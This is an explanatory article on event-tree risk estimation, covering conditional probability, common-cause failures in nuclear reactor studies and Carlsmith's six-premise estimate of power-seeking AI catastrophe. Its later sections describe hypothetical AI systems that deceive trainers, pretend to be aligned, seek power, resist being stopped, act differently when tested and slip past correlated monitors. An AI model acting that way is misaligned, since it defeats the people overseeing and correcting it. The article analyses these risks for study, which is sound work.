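# Estimating the risk of AI-caused extinction with event trees

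## What an event tree is and how its probabilities multiply

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later event, with a probability on every branch. Risk analysts use event trees to estimate the chance of outcomes that are too rare to estimate from past frequency. Few nuclear reactors have melted down, for example, but engineers know roughly how often pipes break and how often emergency pumps fail to start, and a tree lets them combine those figures into an estimate of the chance of a meltdown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to nuclear and aerospace engineering and names the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as its first large-scale application.

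Forecasters now use the same method to estimate how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, though they have even less of a record to go on. They divide the question into smaller ones. Will someone build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous? If so, will people lose control of them? If that happens, will everyone die? Forecasters estimate a probability for each step and multiply them to get the probability of extinction. The result is right only if each probability assumes that the earlier events in the tree have happened. A forecaster who overlooks this can be wrong by a factor of nearly three after three steps, and by far more when the events are rare.

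### Event trees and fault trees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) uses a parachute jump as an example of a very small event tree. The tree starts with the jump, after which the main chute works or fails. If it works, the jumper lands safely and that branch ends. If it fails, the reserve chute works or fails, and the jumper dies only if the reserve fails too. A transition is one step in the tree, from the events that have happened so far to the next one. A pathway is a complete sequence of events that ends in the outcome of interest, here the jump followed by the failure of both chutes.

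Suppose the main chute fails on 1 jump in 1,000, and the reserve fails on 1 in 50 of the jumps where the main has already failed. Then both fail on 1 jump in 50,000. A manufacturer that tested reserve chutes on ordinary jumps might find a failure rate of 1 in 500. Using that rate in this tree would make death look ten times rarer than it is, because jumps on which the main chute fails more often involve careless packing or a tumbling jumper, which make the reserve more likely to fail too.

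A fault tree works in the other direction, from a bad outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, joined by AND and OR. The Commission's example traces the failure of the reserve chute to causes such as a tangled chute, a broken rip cord and a dead battery in the device that opens the chute automatically. Any one of the causes joined by OR is enough, while causes joined by AND must all occur. For example, if either the rip cord or the automatic device can open the chute, then the chute stays shut only when both fail. Analysts often use the two diagrams together, with an event tree for the order of events and a fault tree for the probability on one of its branches.

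*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sketches a pathway to AI-caused extinction that would make a longer tree. A hazardous AI process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own argument, since evidence that harm could spread widely is not evidence that nobody could recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on the steps, and they warn that some catastrophes would skip steps or combine several.

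### The endpoint and the date

A forecast needs a defined endpoint. Sienicki and Sienicki take human extinction to mean that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Existential catastrophe also includes an irreversible collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, either of which people could survive.

The outcome also needs a date. If the chance of extinction were a steady 0.1% a year, the probability would be about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century, so two forecasters who agree on the annual risk could publish numbers that differ by a factor of nearly ten. Every step in the tree has to use the same date. Suppose the question is extinction by 2100, and the first step is that AI systems escape human control by 2100. The escape might not happen until the 2090s, which would leave little time for the remaining steps. The probability of the next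 step has to account for this, so an estimate made for a different deadline can't simply be reused.

In reactor engineers' event trees, the first event usually has a frequency, such as the number of pipe breaks per reactor per year, and the later branches have probabilities. A frequency is an expected number of occurrences per unit of time, while a probability has no unit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that people wrongly use the two words interchangeably. Extinction can happen only once, and forecasts of it normally give the probability that it will happen by a certain date.

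### Conditions for the outcome and conditions for one pathway

Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps gives the probability of the outcome only if every step is a necessary condition, meaning that the outcome cannot happen without it. Other conditions are needed for only one pathway, and the outcome can still happen by another. For example, misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend, is a condition for some AI takeovers but not for every AI disaster, because a person might use an obedient system to do enormous harm.

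Sienicki and Sienicki object on these grounds to formulas that multiply capability, autonomy, access and other factors into a single risk score. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so anyone who uses such a formula assumes that every factor is indispensable and has to defend that assumption for the particular pathway. Continued operation, for example, is not always necessary, because an AI system might take one action with lasting effects and never run again.

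The encyclopedia entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, distinguishes models in which all the conditions must hold from models in which any one is enough. It cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-condition argument about power-seeking AI as an example of the first kind, and an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares as an example of the second. It also describes a mixed case, in which disaster follows if conditions 1 and 2 both hold or if condition 3 holds. Suppose conditions 1 and 2 have a 0.2 probability of both holding, and condition 3 has a probability of 0.1 regardless of the other two. Someone who treats all three as necessary multiplies 0.2 by 0.1 and gets 0.02. The true probability of disaster is at least 0.2, because conditions 1 and 2 are enough to cause it without condition 3.

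A simple identity shows what goes missing. For any event A,

P(outcome) = P(outcome and A) + P(outcome and not A).

A chain of steps that begins with event A gives the probability that A happens and leads to extinction. If extinction can't happen without A, this is the total risk. Otherwise, analysts also have to estimate the probability of extinction without A. An estimate that covers only one of several pathways is a minimum for the total risk. To get the total, analysts have to add the probabilities of the other pathways without counting any overlap twice.

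### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Drawing two cards from a shuffled deck illustrates the remaining terms. Let A be the event that the first card is an ace and B that the second card is an ace. The marginal probability of an event is its probability when we assume nothing about other events. For B it is 4/52, or 1 in 13, the same as for A, because the second card is as likely to be an ace as the first. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B if A happens. When the first card is an ace, three aces remain among the other 51 cards, so P(B|A) is 3/51, or 1 in 17. The joint probability of A and B is the probability that both happen, which is P(A) × P(B|A) = 1/13 × 1/17, or 1 in 221.

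Two events are independent if learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(B|A) = P(B). Successive tosses of a fair coin are independent, but the two aces are not. Two events are mutually exclusive if they cannot both happen. A single card cannot be both an ace and a king. People sometimes confuse the two terms, though they are close to opposites, because learning that one of two mutually exclusive events happened tells you that the other did not.

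An analyst can multiply the marginal probabilities of events to get their joint probability only if the events are independent. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for reactor analysts, Vesely and colleagues (1981) write that when two failures A and B are not independent, the probability of both "may be significantly greater than P(A)P(B)", and that it equals P(A) if B happens whenever A does. For example, a backup that always fails when the main safety system fails adds no safety.

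### The chain rule

The rule for multiplying along a tree follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B|A) is the share of A's probability in which B happens as well:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

Now treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule to it and a third event, C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C|A and B).

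Replacing P(A and B) with the product above gives the chain rule for three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

A fourth event would add a fourth factor, its probability given the first three, and each later event would add another in the same way. This works as long as the earlier events have some chance of all happening, since otherwise the conditional probabilities are undefined.

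The chain rule holds whether or not the events are independent, even when one causes or prevents another, as long as each factor is conditional on all the events before it in the chain. The events can go in any order. P(B) × P(A|B) gives the same joint probability as P(A) × P(B|A), although the individual factors may differ. Most forecasters use chronological order because the resulting questions are easier to think about.

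For example, the probability of drawing four aces in a row from a standard deck, without replacement, is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. The factors shrink because each ace drawn leaves fewer in the deck. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities, each 1/13, ignores this and gives 1 in 28,561, which is about nine times too high. In forecasts of disaster, multiplying marginal probabilities tends to give a result that is too low.

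### Three events in a hard or an easy world

In this example, an outcome requires three events: AI developers fail to make their systems safe (A), tests fail to reveal the problem (B), and governments fail to step in (C). The world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy", and nobody knows which it is. Each event has probability 0.8 in a hard world and 0.1 in an easy one. Within each type of world, the events are independent, so in a hard world the probability of B is still 0.8 after we learn that A has happened.

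The marginal probability of each event is the average over the two types, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A forecaster who estimates each event separately gets 0.45 for all three. Multiplying these gives 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.091, or about 1 in 11.

That answer is wrong, which we can see by imagining 10,000 worlds, half of them hard, and removing the ones in which an event doesn't happen.

| Worlds remaining | Hard | Easy | Total | Share of the previous total |
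|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | |
| After A | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.45 |
| After A and B | 3,200 | 50 | 3,250 | 0.722 |
| After A, B and C | 2,560 | 5 | 2,565 | 0.789 |

All three events happen in 2,565 worlds out of 10,000, so the joint probability is 0.2565, about 1 in 4. The chain rule gives the same result from the last column: 0.45 × 0.722 × 0.789 ≈ 0.256. Multiplying the marginals underestimated this probability by a factor of 2.8. If any one of the three events were enough to cause the outcome, the same dependence would instead make the outcome less likely.

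The conditional probabilities rise from 0.45 to 0.722 and then 0.789 because each event is evidence that the world is hard. A is eight times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so when A happens, the odds of a hard world rise from 1:1 (50%) to 8:1 (89%). After B, they are 64:1 (98%). The probability of the next event therefore rises towards 0.8, its value in a hard world, but can never exceed it.

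This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for working back from an observation to its possible causes. Vesely and colleagues teach it to reactor analysts with an example about three identical-looking cartons of resistors. The first holds nine resistors, two of them made by company Z; the second holds six, with three from Z; the third holds nine, with four from Z. Someone picks a carton at random and takes two resistors from it, and both turn out to be from Z. Before the draw, each carton had a one in three chance of being picked. Afterwards, the probability that it was the first carton is 7%, the second 51% and the third 42%. The type of world in the example above is like the chosen carton, because nobody can see it directly but every event gives some evidence about it.

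One event does not cause the next in either example. A and B go together because both depend on the type of world, which is a shared cause. A shared cause is a condition that changes the probability of several events at once. So a forecaster who finds no causal link between two steps still has to check for a shared cause before treating them as independent.

Conditioning on too little also produces errors, though smaller ones. Suppose a forecaster conditions each event only on the one just before it. P(C|B) is 0.722, the same as P(B|A), so the product becomes 0.45 × 0.722 × 0.722 = 0.235, which is 8% too low. Conditioning every event on the same starting point can also give the wrong answer. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the probabilities of avoiding extinction, avoiding permanent collapse and avoiding permanent disempowerment, each conditional on the same hazardous process. The product of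 these probabilities is not, in general, the probability of avoiding all three, because the outcomes can overlap and share causes.

It is also possible to err in the other direction by assuming the hard world from the start. Someone who does this will answer 0.8 to every question and get 0.512, twice the true figure. The first factor has to be 0.45, which still includes the easy worlds, and only the later factors exclude most of them.

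Shared causes of this kind are common in AI forecasts. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, which they think is rarely justified. In a cyberattack, for example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so if one step turns out easier than expected, the others probably will too. Modeling these correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small, and add that the extra numbers may be so uncertain that they are not worth including.

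### How much the marginals leave open

A forecaster who knows only that three events each have a probability of 0.45 knows very little about the chance that all three happen, because many kinds of world are compatible with those marginal probabilities. The table below varies how much hard and easy worlds differ, while keeping the two types equally likely and each event's marginal probability at 0.45.

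| Each event in a hard world | Each event in an easy world | B given A | C given A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.091 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.122 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.789 | 0.257 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.365 |

The joint probability could be higher still, up to 0.45 if the three events always occur together or not at all. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely event, because that event happens whenever all three do.

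The joint probability can also be as low as zero. A and B might exclude each other, which is possible because their probabilities add up to only 0.9. With AI, a weaker form of this dependence could arise if an early accident frightened governments into adopting rules that made the later steps less likely. This would lower the joint probability below 0.091, as it does with the aces.

The probability that all the events happen can be no higher than the smallest of the marginals. Its lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each event fails to happen, or zero if the result is negative. Here each of the three events fails with probability 0.55, so the sum is 1.65 and the lower limit is zero. The marginals therefore allow anything from 0 to 0.45, and narrowing that range to 0.2565 requires knowing how the events depend on one another.

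The range is narrower if every event is likely and the list is short. Three events with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability between 0.7 and 0.9, so the 0.729 we get by assuming independence cannot be far off. With ten such events, the range is 0 to 0.9, and assuming independence gives 0.35. For rare events, the proportional error can be much larger. If three safety systems each fail once in a thousand demands, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion if the failures are independent, but could be as high as one in a thousand if they are not.

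## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and failures with a shared cause

Nuclear plants rely on backup systems to stop a small failure from becoming a disaster, so reactor engineers had to work out where their own plants fell between one in a billion and one in a thousand. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead an estimate of the risk. Sixty people took part over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its report number.

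The team concentrated on core melts, in which the fuel overheats and melts, because they concluded that nothing else could release large amounts of radioactivity. Commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record rules out very little, since there would be a 5% chance of seeing no melts in 200 reactor-years even if one happened every 67 reactor-years on average. The team therefore had to build an estimate from the failure rates of parts. Earlier attempts to do this had given wildly inconsistent results, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Before the study, Stephen Hanauer, a safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

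### From a broken pipe to a melted core

The study's simplified example starts when a large pipe breaks in the reactor's cooling system. The water is under high pressure, so some of it flashes to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt unless other water reaches it soon. The outcome then depends, in order, on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters clean the air inside the building, and whether the containment building holds. Each of the four can succeed or fail, which gives 16 possible sequences. None of the other systems can run without power, so deleting the choices that follow a power failure removes about half of the sequences.

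The team put the frequency of a large pipe break at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They estimated that a break followed by failure of the emergency water injection would happen about twice in a million reactor-years, which implies that injection fails after roughly 1 break in 50. While working this out, they found that a break in one part of the piping could send a piece of a pump's flywheel into the low-pressure injection system, so the same accident that made injection necessary could also destroy the system that provided it. If injection failed, the core would melt and almost certainly burn through the floor of the containment building into the ground, where the soil would trap much of the radioactivity.

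Another sequence shows how much the conditions matter. The team estimated that a reactor lost power from the grid about once in five years. When that happened, the auxiliary system that feeds water to the steam generators failed 1.5 times in 10,000, compared with 0.4 times in 10,000 when the grid was working. The main reason was that some of its pumps then depended on a diesel generator that two reactors shared. Grid power stayed off for more than about an hour in one case out of five, too long to save the core by other means. The frequency of a core melt by this pathway was therefore

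0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per reactor-year,

or 6 in a million. With the failure rate for normal conditions, the answer would have been 1.6 in a million, nearly four times too low. This is the chain rule from the previous section, applied to pumps.

Fault trees supplied most of the probabilities on the branches. The safety systems need both alternating current, which drives the pumps, and direct current, which runs the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either disables them, so an OR joins the two failures. If each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of losing power is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators at the plant. Both sources must fail for it to be lost, so an AND joins those failures. The analysts continued downwards until they reached pumps, valves and human errors for which they had failure data. Reactors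 had not run long enough to supply all the data, so the team also used records from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants.

Adding up the pathways gave a frequency of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. For the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. In one of the two reactor types, small pipe breaks contributed about 20 melts per million reactor-years and large ones about 3, because small breaks were more common and the backup for them was not much more reliable.

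### When backups fail together

In March 1975, while the team was revising its draft, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama held a candle near electrical cables to look for air leaks. The flame set fire to the foam sealing the gap around them. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. Those systems were supposed to back one another up, but their cables ran close together. Operators kept the core covered with water by using pumps meant for other purposes.

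Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several components or systems fail together. Besides a fire, the cause might be a design error in every valve of the same model, or a technician who makes the same maintenance mistake on every pump.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to put numbers on the problem. It splits the failures of each barrier into two kinds. A fraction β comes from shared causes that disable every barrier at once, and the rest happen independently. If each barrier fails with probability *p*, then two barriers both fail with probability of about

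βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands. If all failures are independent (β = 0), both barriers fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), shared failures disable both barriers in 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, demands, and independent failures add less than 1% to that figure. The probability that the second barrier fails when the first has failed is then about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

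| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two barriers both fail | Three barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once a tenth of failures have a shared cause, adding a third barrier makes almost no difference. Finding and removing shared causes helps much more. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every barrier, when a real one might disable only two out of three. Its answer also depends almost entirely on β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, which analysts have to estimate from cases where barriers failed together.

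Rasmussen's team spent much of its effort on failures with a shared cause. If one system's failure would disable others, the team set the probability of those other failures, given the first, to 1. Where the strength of the dependence was unknown, the team sometimes took a value between the extremes. For example, if an earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling each of two systems, the chance of losing both could be anything from 1 in a million, if the failures were independent, to 1 in 1,000, if they always happened together. The team chose 3 in 100,000, roughly the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

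The Reactor Safety Study originally judged, without a calculation, that fires added little to the risk. After the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, it estimated that fires would cause about 1 core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the figure for all other causes combined. It kept its original judgment because this addition fell within its stated uncertainty, but warned that the estimate was based on one particular fire.

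### The Lewis review

The study drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group of seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. The group included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended that the Commission use it more. They rejected the claim that event trees and fault trees are fundamentally flawed, reasoning that the trees only apply logic. The difficulties lay in the data, the statistics and the completeness of the list of accidents.

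The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They judged its factor of 5 too small but did not offer a replacement. One reason was that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the differences. Another was the treatment of common-cause failures, which may have made the estimate too low. But the team had also given no credit for the kind of improvisation that saved the core at Browns Ferry, and this may have made the estimate too high.

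The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned the chance that three neighboring control rods would fail to enter the core when needed. Each rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If all three failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, which is in effect a β of 0.01, the figure would be 1 in a million. The study's team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The 1 in a trillion figure was absurdly low, yet including it made the result 1,000 times lower than 1 in a million. A simple average would have been about 1 in 2 million.

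The effect on the rest of the study was smaller than this example suggests. The reviewers cited an estimate for failure of the whole shutdown system, based on one real failure found during a test in Germany and 659 reactor-years of experience. That estimate was four to five times higher than the study's figure.

They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that core melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could show. By contrast, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electric power industry, concluded that the study's average was probably 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor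 of 13.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. But the Commission kept the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, which now plays a major role in how it regulates.

### What later accidents showed

In March 1979, six months after the review, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had been a good guide to which kinds of accident mattered, since it named unplanned shutdowns, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research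 and regulation did not reflect this finding.

The accident is weaker evidence about the overall frequency of core melts. Roughly 100 US power reactors have run for more than forty years since the study, giving over 4,000 reactor-years with one melt. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were right, there would be an 18% chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years. One melt in that time is compatible with any frequency from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 800, so the operating record has not shown whether the estimate was right. The plants also changed after Three Mile Island, so the risk was not constant over the period.

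The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan in 2011 was a common-cause failure on a larger scale. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the resulting tsunami flooded most of its emergency diesel generators. These were the two failures that Rasmussen's team had joined with an AND in their example. Three reactors melted down from the same cause, so counting them as independent accidents would repeat the error. The team had considered floods and tidal waves at American plants but expected them to add little to the risk.

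### What carries over to AI

The same rules for combining probabilities apply to AI, and so does the need to look for shared causes. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors to catch harmful actions by another AI system, and each monitor misses 1 such action in 1,000. If the company built both monitors from the same model, they would probably miss many of the same actions. If they shared a tenth of their misses, about 1 harmful action in 10,000 would get past both, compared with 1 in a million if their misses were independent. The company could estimate the shared fraction from tests, but might not know whether real attempts would resemble the tests.

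The data are much harder to carry over. A reactor's fault tree ends in parts such as pumps and valves, which engineers designed for known purposes and whose failures they can count. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers produce an AI model through an automatic process, not by assembling parts like these. The process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, so developers have no complete blueprint of how the model works. They also release new systems quickly, and a failure record for last year's model may not apply to this year's.

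The list of ways to fail is also harder to complete for AI. Rasmussen's team could not prove they had found every accident, but they knew a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, which narrowed the search. Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, write that engineers can specify and bound the failure modes of nuclear and aerospace systems, but not those of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. An incomplete list gives only a lower bound on the risk, which can help people compare safety measures but cannot show that a system is safe enough.

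Rasmussen's team also left out sabotage and other deliberate acts. AI forecasters can't do the same, because many of the pathways they worry about involve people who adapt their attacks or AI systems that deliberately evade safeguards and, unlike valves, may behave differently when tested.

No one can check an estimate of AI-caused extinction against past extinctions. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of a risk model instead. For example, researchers can run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the results with the risk model's estimate for that step. Such trial results are the closest equivalent to a reactor pump's failure record.

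## Carlsmith's six-step argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how seriously to take such risks. He had no failure records to work from. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. This is probably the best-known estimate of its kind, and even Thorstad, who criticizes the argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, uses it there as a leading statement of the case for concern.

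### The systems it concerns

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. Advanced capability means that an AI system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

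AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A system that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses what to write in order to advance an objective.

The danger comes from misaligned objectives. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation for lack of skill with a skilled employee who steals from the company. A misaligned AI system resembles the second employee. Most objectives are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, so a misaligned system with strategic awareness would often have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Radioactive contamination from a melted reactor is hard to clean up, but it doesn't adapt to defeat the cleanup.

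A system could be safe enough without being perfectly aligned. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS means power-seeking) if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. Developers could achieve this by shaping the system's objectives, limiting its abilities or controlling the situations it faces.

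### The six premises and their probabilities

The table gives each premise, its probability if all the premises above it are true, and the product of the probabilities down to that row. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe by this pathway if every premise down to that row is true, which is the product of the remaining premises' probabilities.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Product of the rest |
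|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
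| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | |

For the first premise, Carlsmith relied on his own judgment and on other people's forecasts. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power and trends in machine learning, gave more than a 65% chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected artificial general intelligence by about 2038. AI experts surveyed some years earlier had given inconsistent answers. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording. For the full automation of labor by the same year, it was only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith gave the experts' exact numbers little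 weight, though he thought any probability below 10% would be strangely confident.

Carlsmith gave the second premise 80% mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a company or a series of experiments, for example, involves choosing actions by their likely results. He also says people have an incentive to build APS systems if the cheapest way to build a capable system happens to produce one. In his analogy, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialized programs do the work instead.

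Carlsmith was least sure of the third premise. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, for two main reasons. Developers often train a system to win human approval, and a system much smarter than its trainers might win it by deceiving them. Training also rewards behavior without determining the goal behind it. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting food, sex and status, and many use birth control.

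Practical alignment might be much easier, though. Developers might be able to train away most of the power-seeking they can observe, and Carlsmith noted that they could have 50 years to learn how. A dangerous system also has to look attractive enough to deploy, and testing, regulation and the threat of lawsuits make that less likely. A system might get through by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith thought this was a fairly specific behavior that developers would be looking for. He settled on a probability of 40%.

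If the first three premises hold, many people will have access to systems that are useful but unsafe. Carlsmith thought this made the fourth premise much more likely, and he gave it a probability of 65%. As an analogy, he imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than humans and will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who offers the right rewards. Some people would use them despite the danger, and competitors would feel pressure to do the same. The other 35% reflects the chance that smaller failures would come first and prompt a response, and that companies and governments would work hard to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. For comparison, he cited estimates that the Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

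Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to the fifth premise, that the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of disempowerment. After damage on that scale, governments might recall products or ban some uses of AI. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power, and scientists have not pursued human cloning. The AI systems would also need computing power, money, and factories or willing human helpers, and they might face opposition from other AI systems that people still controlled. But if the first four premises had come true, people would already have failed to prevent AI systems from doing a great deal of damage.

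Carlsmith gave the sixth premise 95% but said little about it. People could survive permanent disempowerment, so his 5% is not an estimate of extinction risk.

Of the 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, 79 percentage points come from the possibility that one of the first three premises is false. There is a 35% chance that APS systems do not become feasible, a 13% chance that they do but without strong incentives to build them, and a 31% chance that there are incentives but safe systems are not much harder to build. The remaining 16 points or so are the chance that the first three premises hold and people still avoid the catastrophe.

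Carlsmith conditions each premise on all the earlier ones, so the calculation follows the chain rule. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims, which is enough for examining the argument, but probabilities for those versions would be marginal, not conditional. Carlsmith's figures are conditional, as the chain rule requires, but he acknowledged that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

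### How much the answer can move

When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. That range doesn't require extreme probabilities. Six premises at 46% each give a product of about 1%, six at 61% give about 5%, and six at 86% give about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

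The result reaches either end of the range only if most of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. Some mistakes would make this more likely by affecting several premises at once. Carlsmith had two general doubts of this kind: specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his numbers, but admitted that this was difficult.

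### Catastrophes that skip a premise

Even if all six numbers are right, 5.1% is too low for the total risk from power-seeking AI, because AI systems could still take power if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith gives three examples. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A misaligned system that nobody wanted to deploy might get out by accident. Systems that don't meet the definition of APS might also seek power.

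Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases, for a total of 6% or 7%, and called this adjustment "especially unprincipled". His estimates imply a 94.9% chance that at least one premise is false, so the extra point or two means that the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe in those worlds is about 1% to 2%. That fits his remark that he would feel much less worried if he learned that a premise was false. Worlds where APS systems are feasible but there are no strong incentives to build them have a 13% probability. If a full point came from those worlds, about 1 in 13 of them would end in catastrophe.

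The adjusted figure still leaves out the risk that people use AI systems to seize power or do terrible harm, the risk that misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and all risk after 2070. These omissions make the product a lower bound only if the six estimates are correct. If Carlsmith set one of them too high, the true probability could be below 5%.

### Shorter and more positive versions

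Carlsmith worried that the number of premises and their gloomy wording might have influenced his answer, so he tried three other versions. The first has only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.55%.

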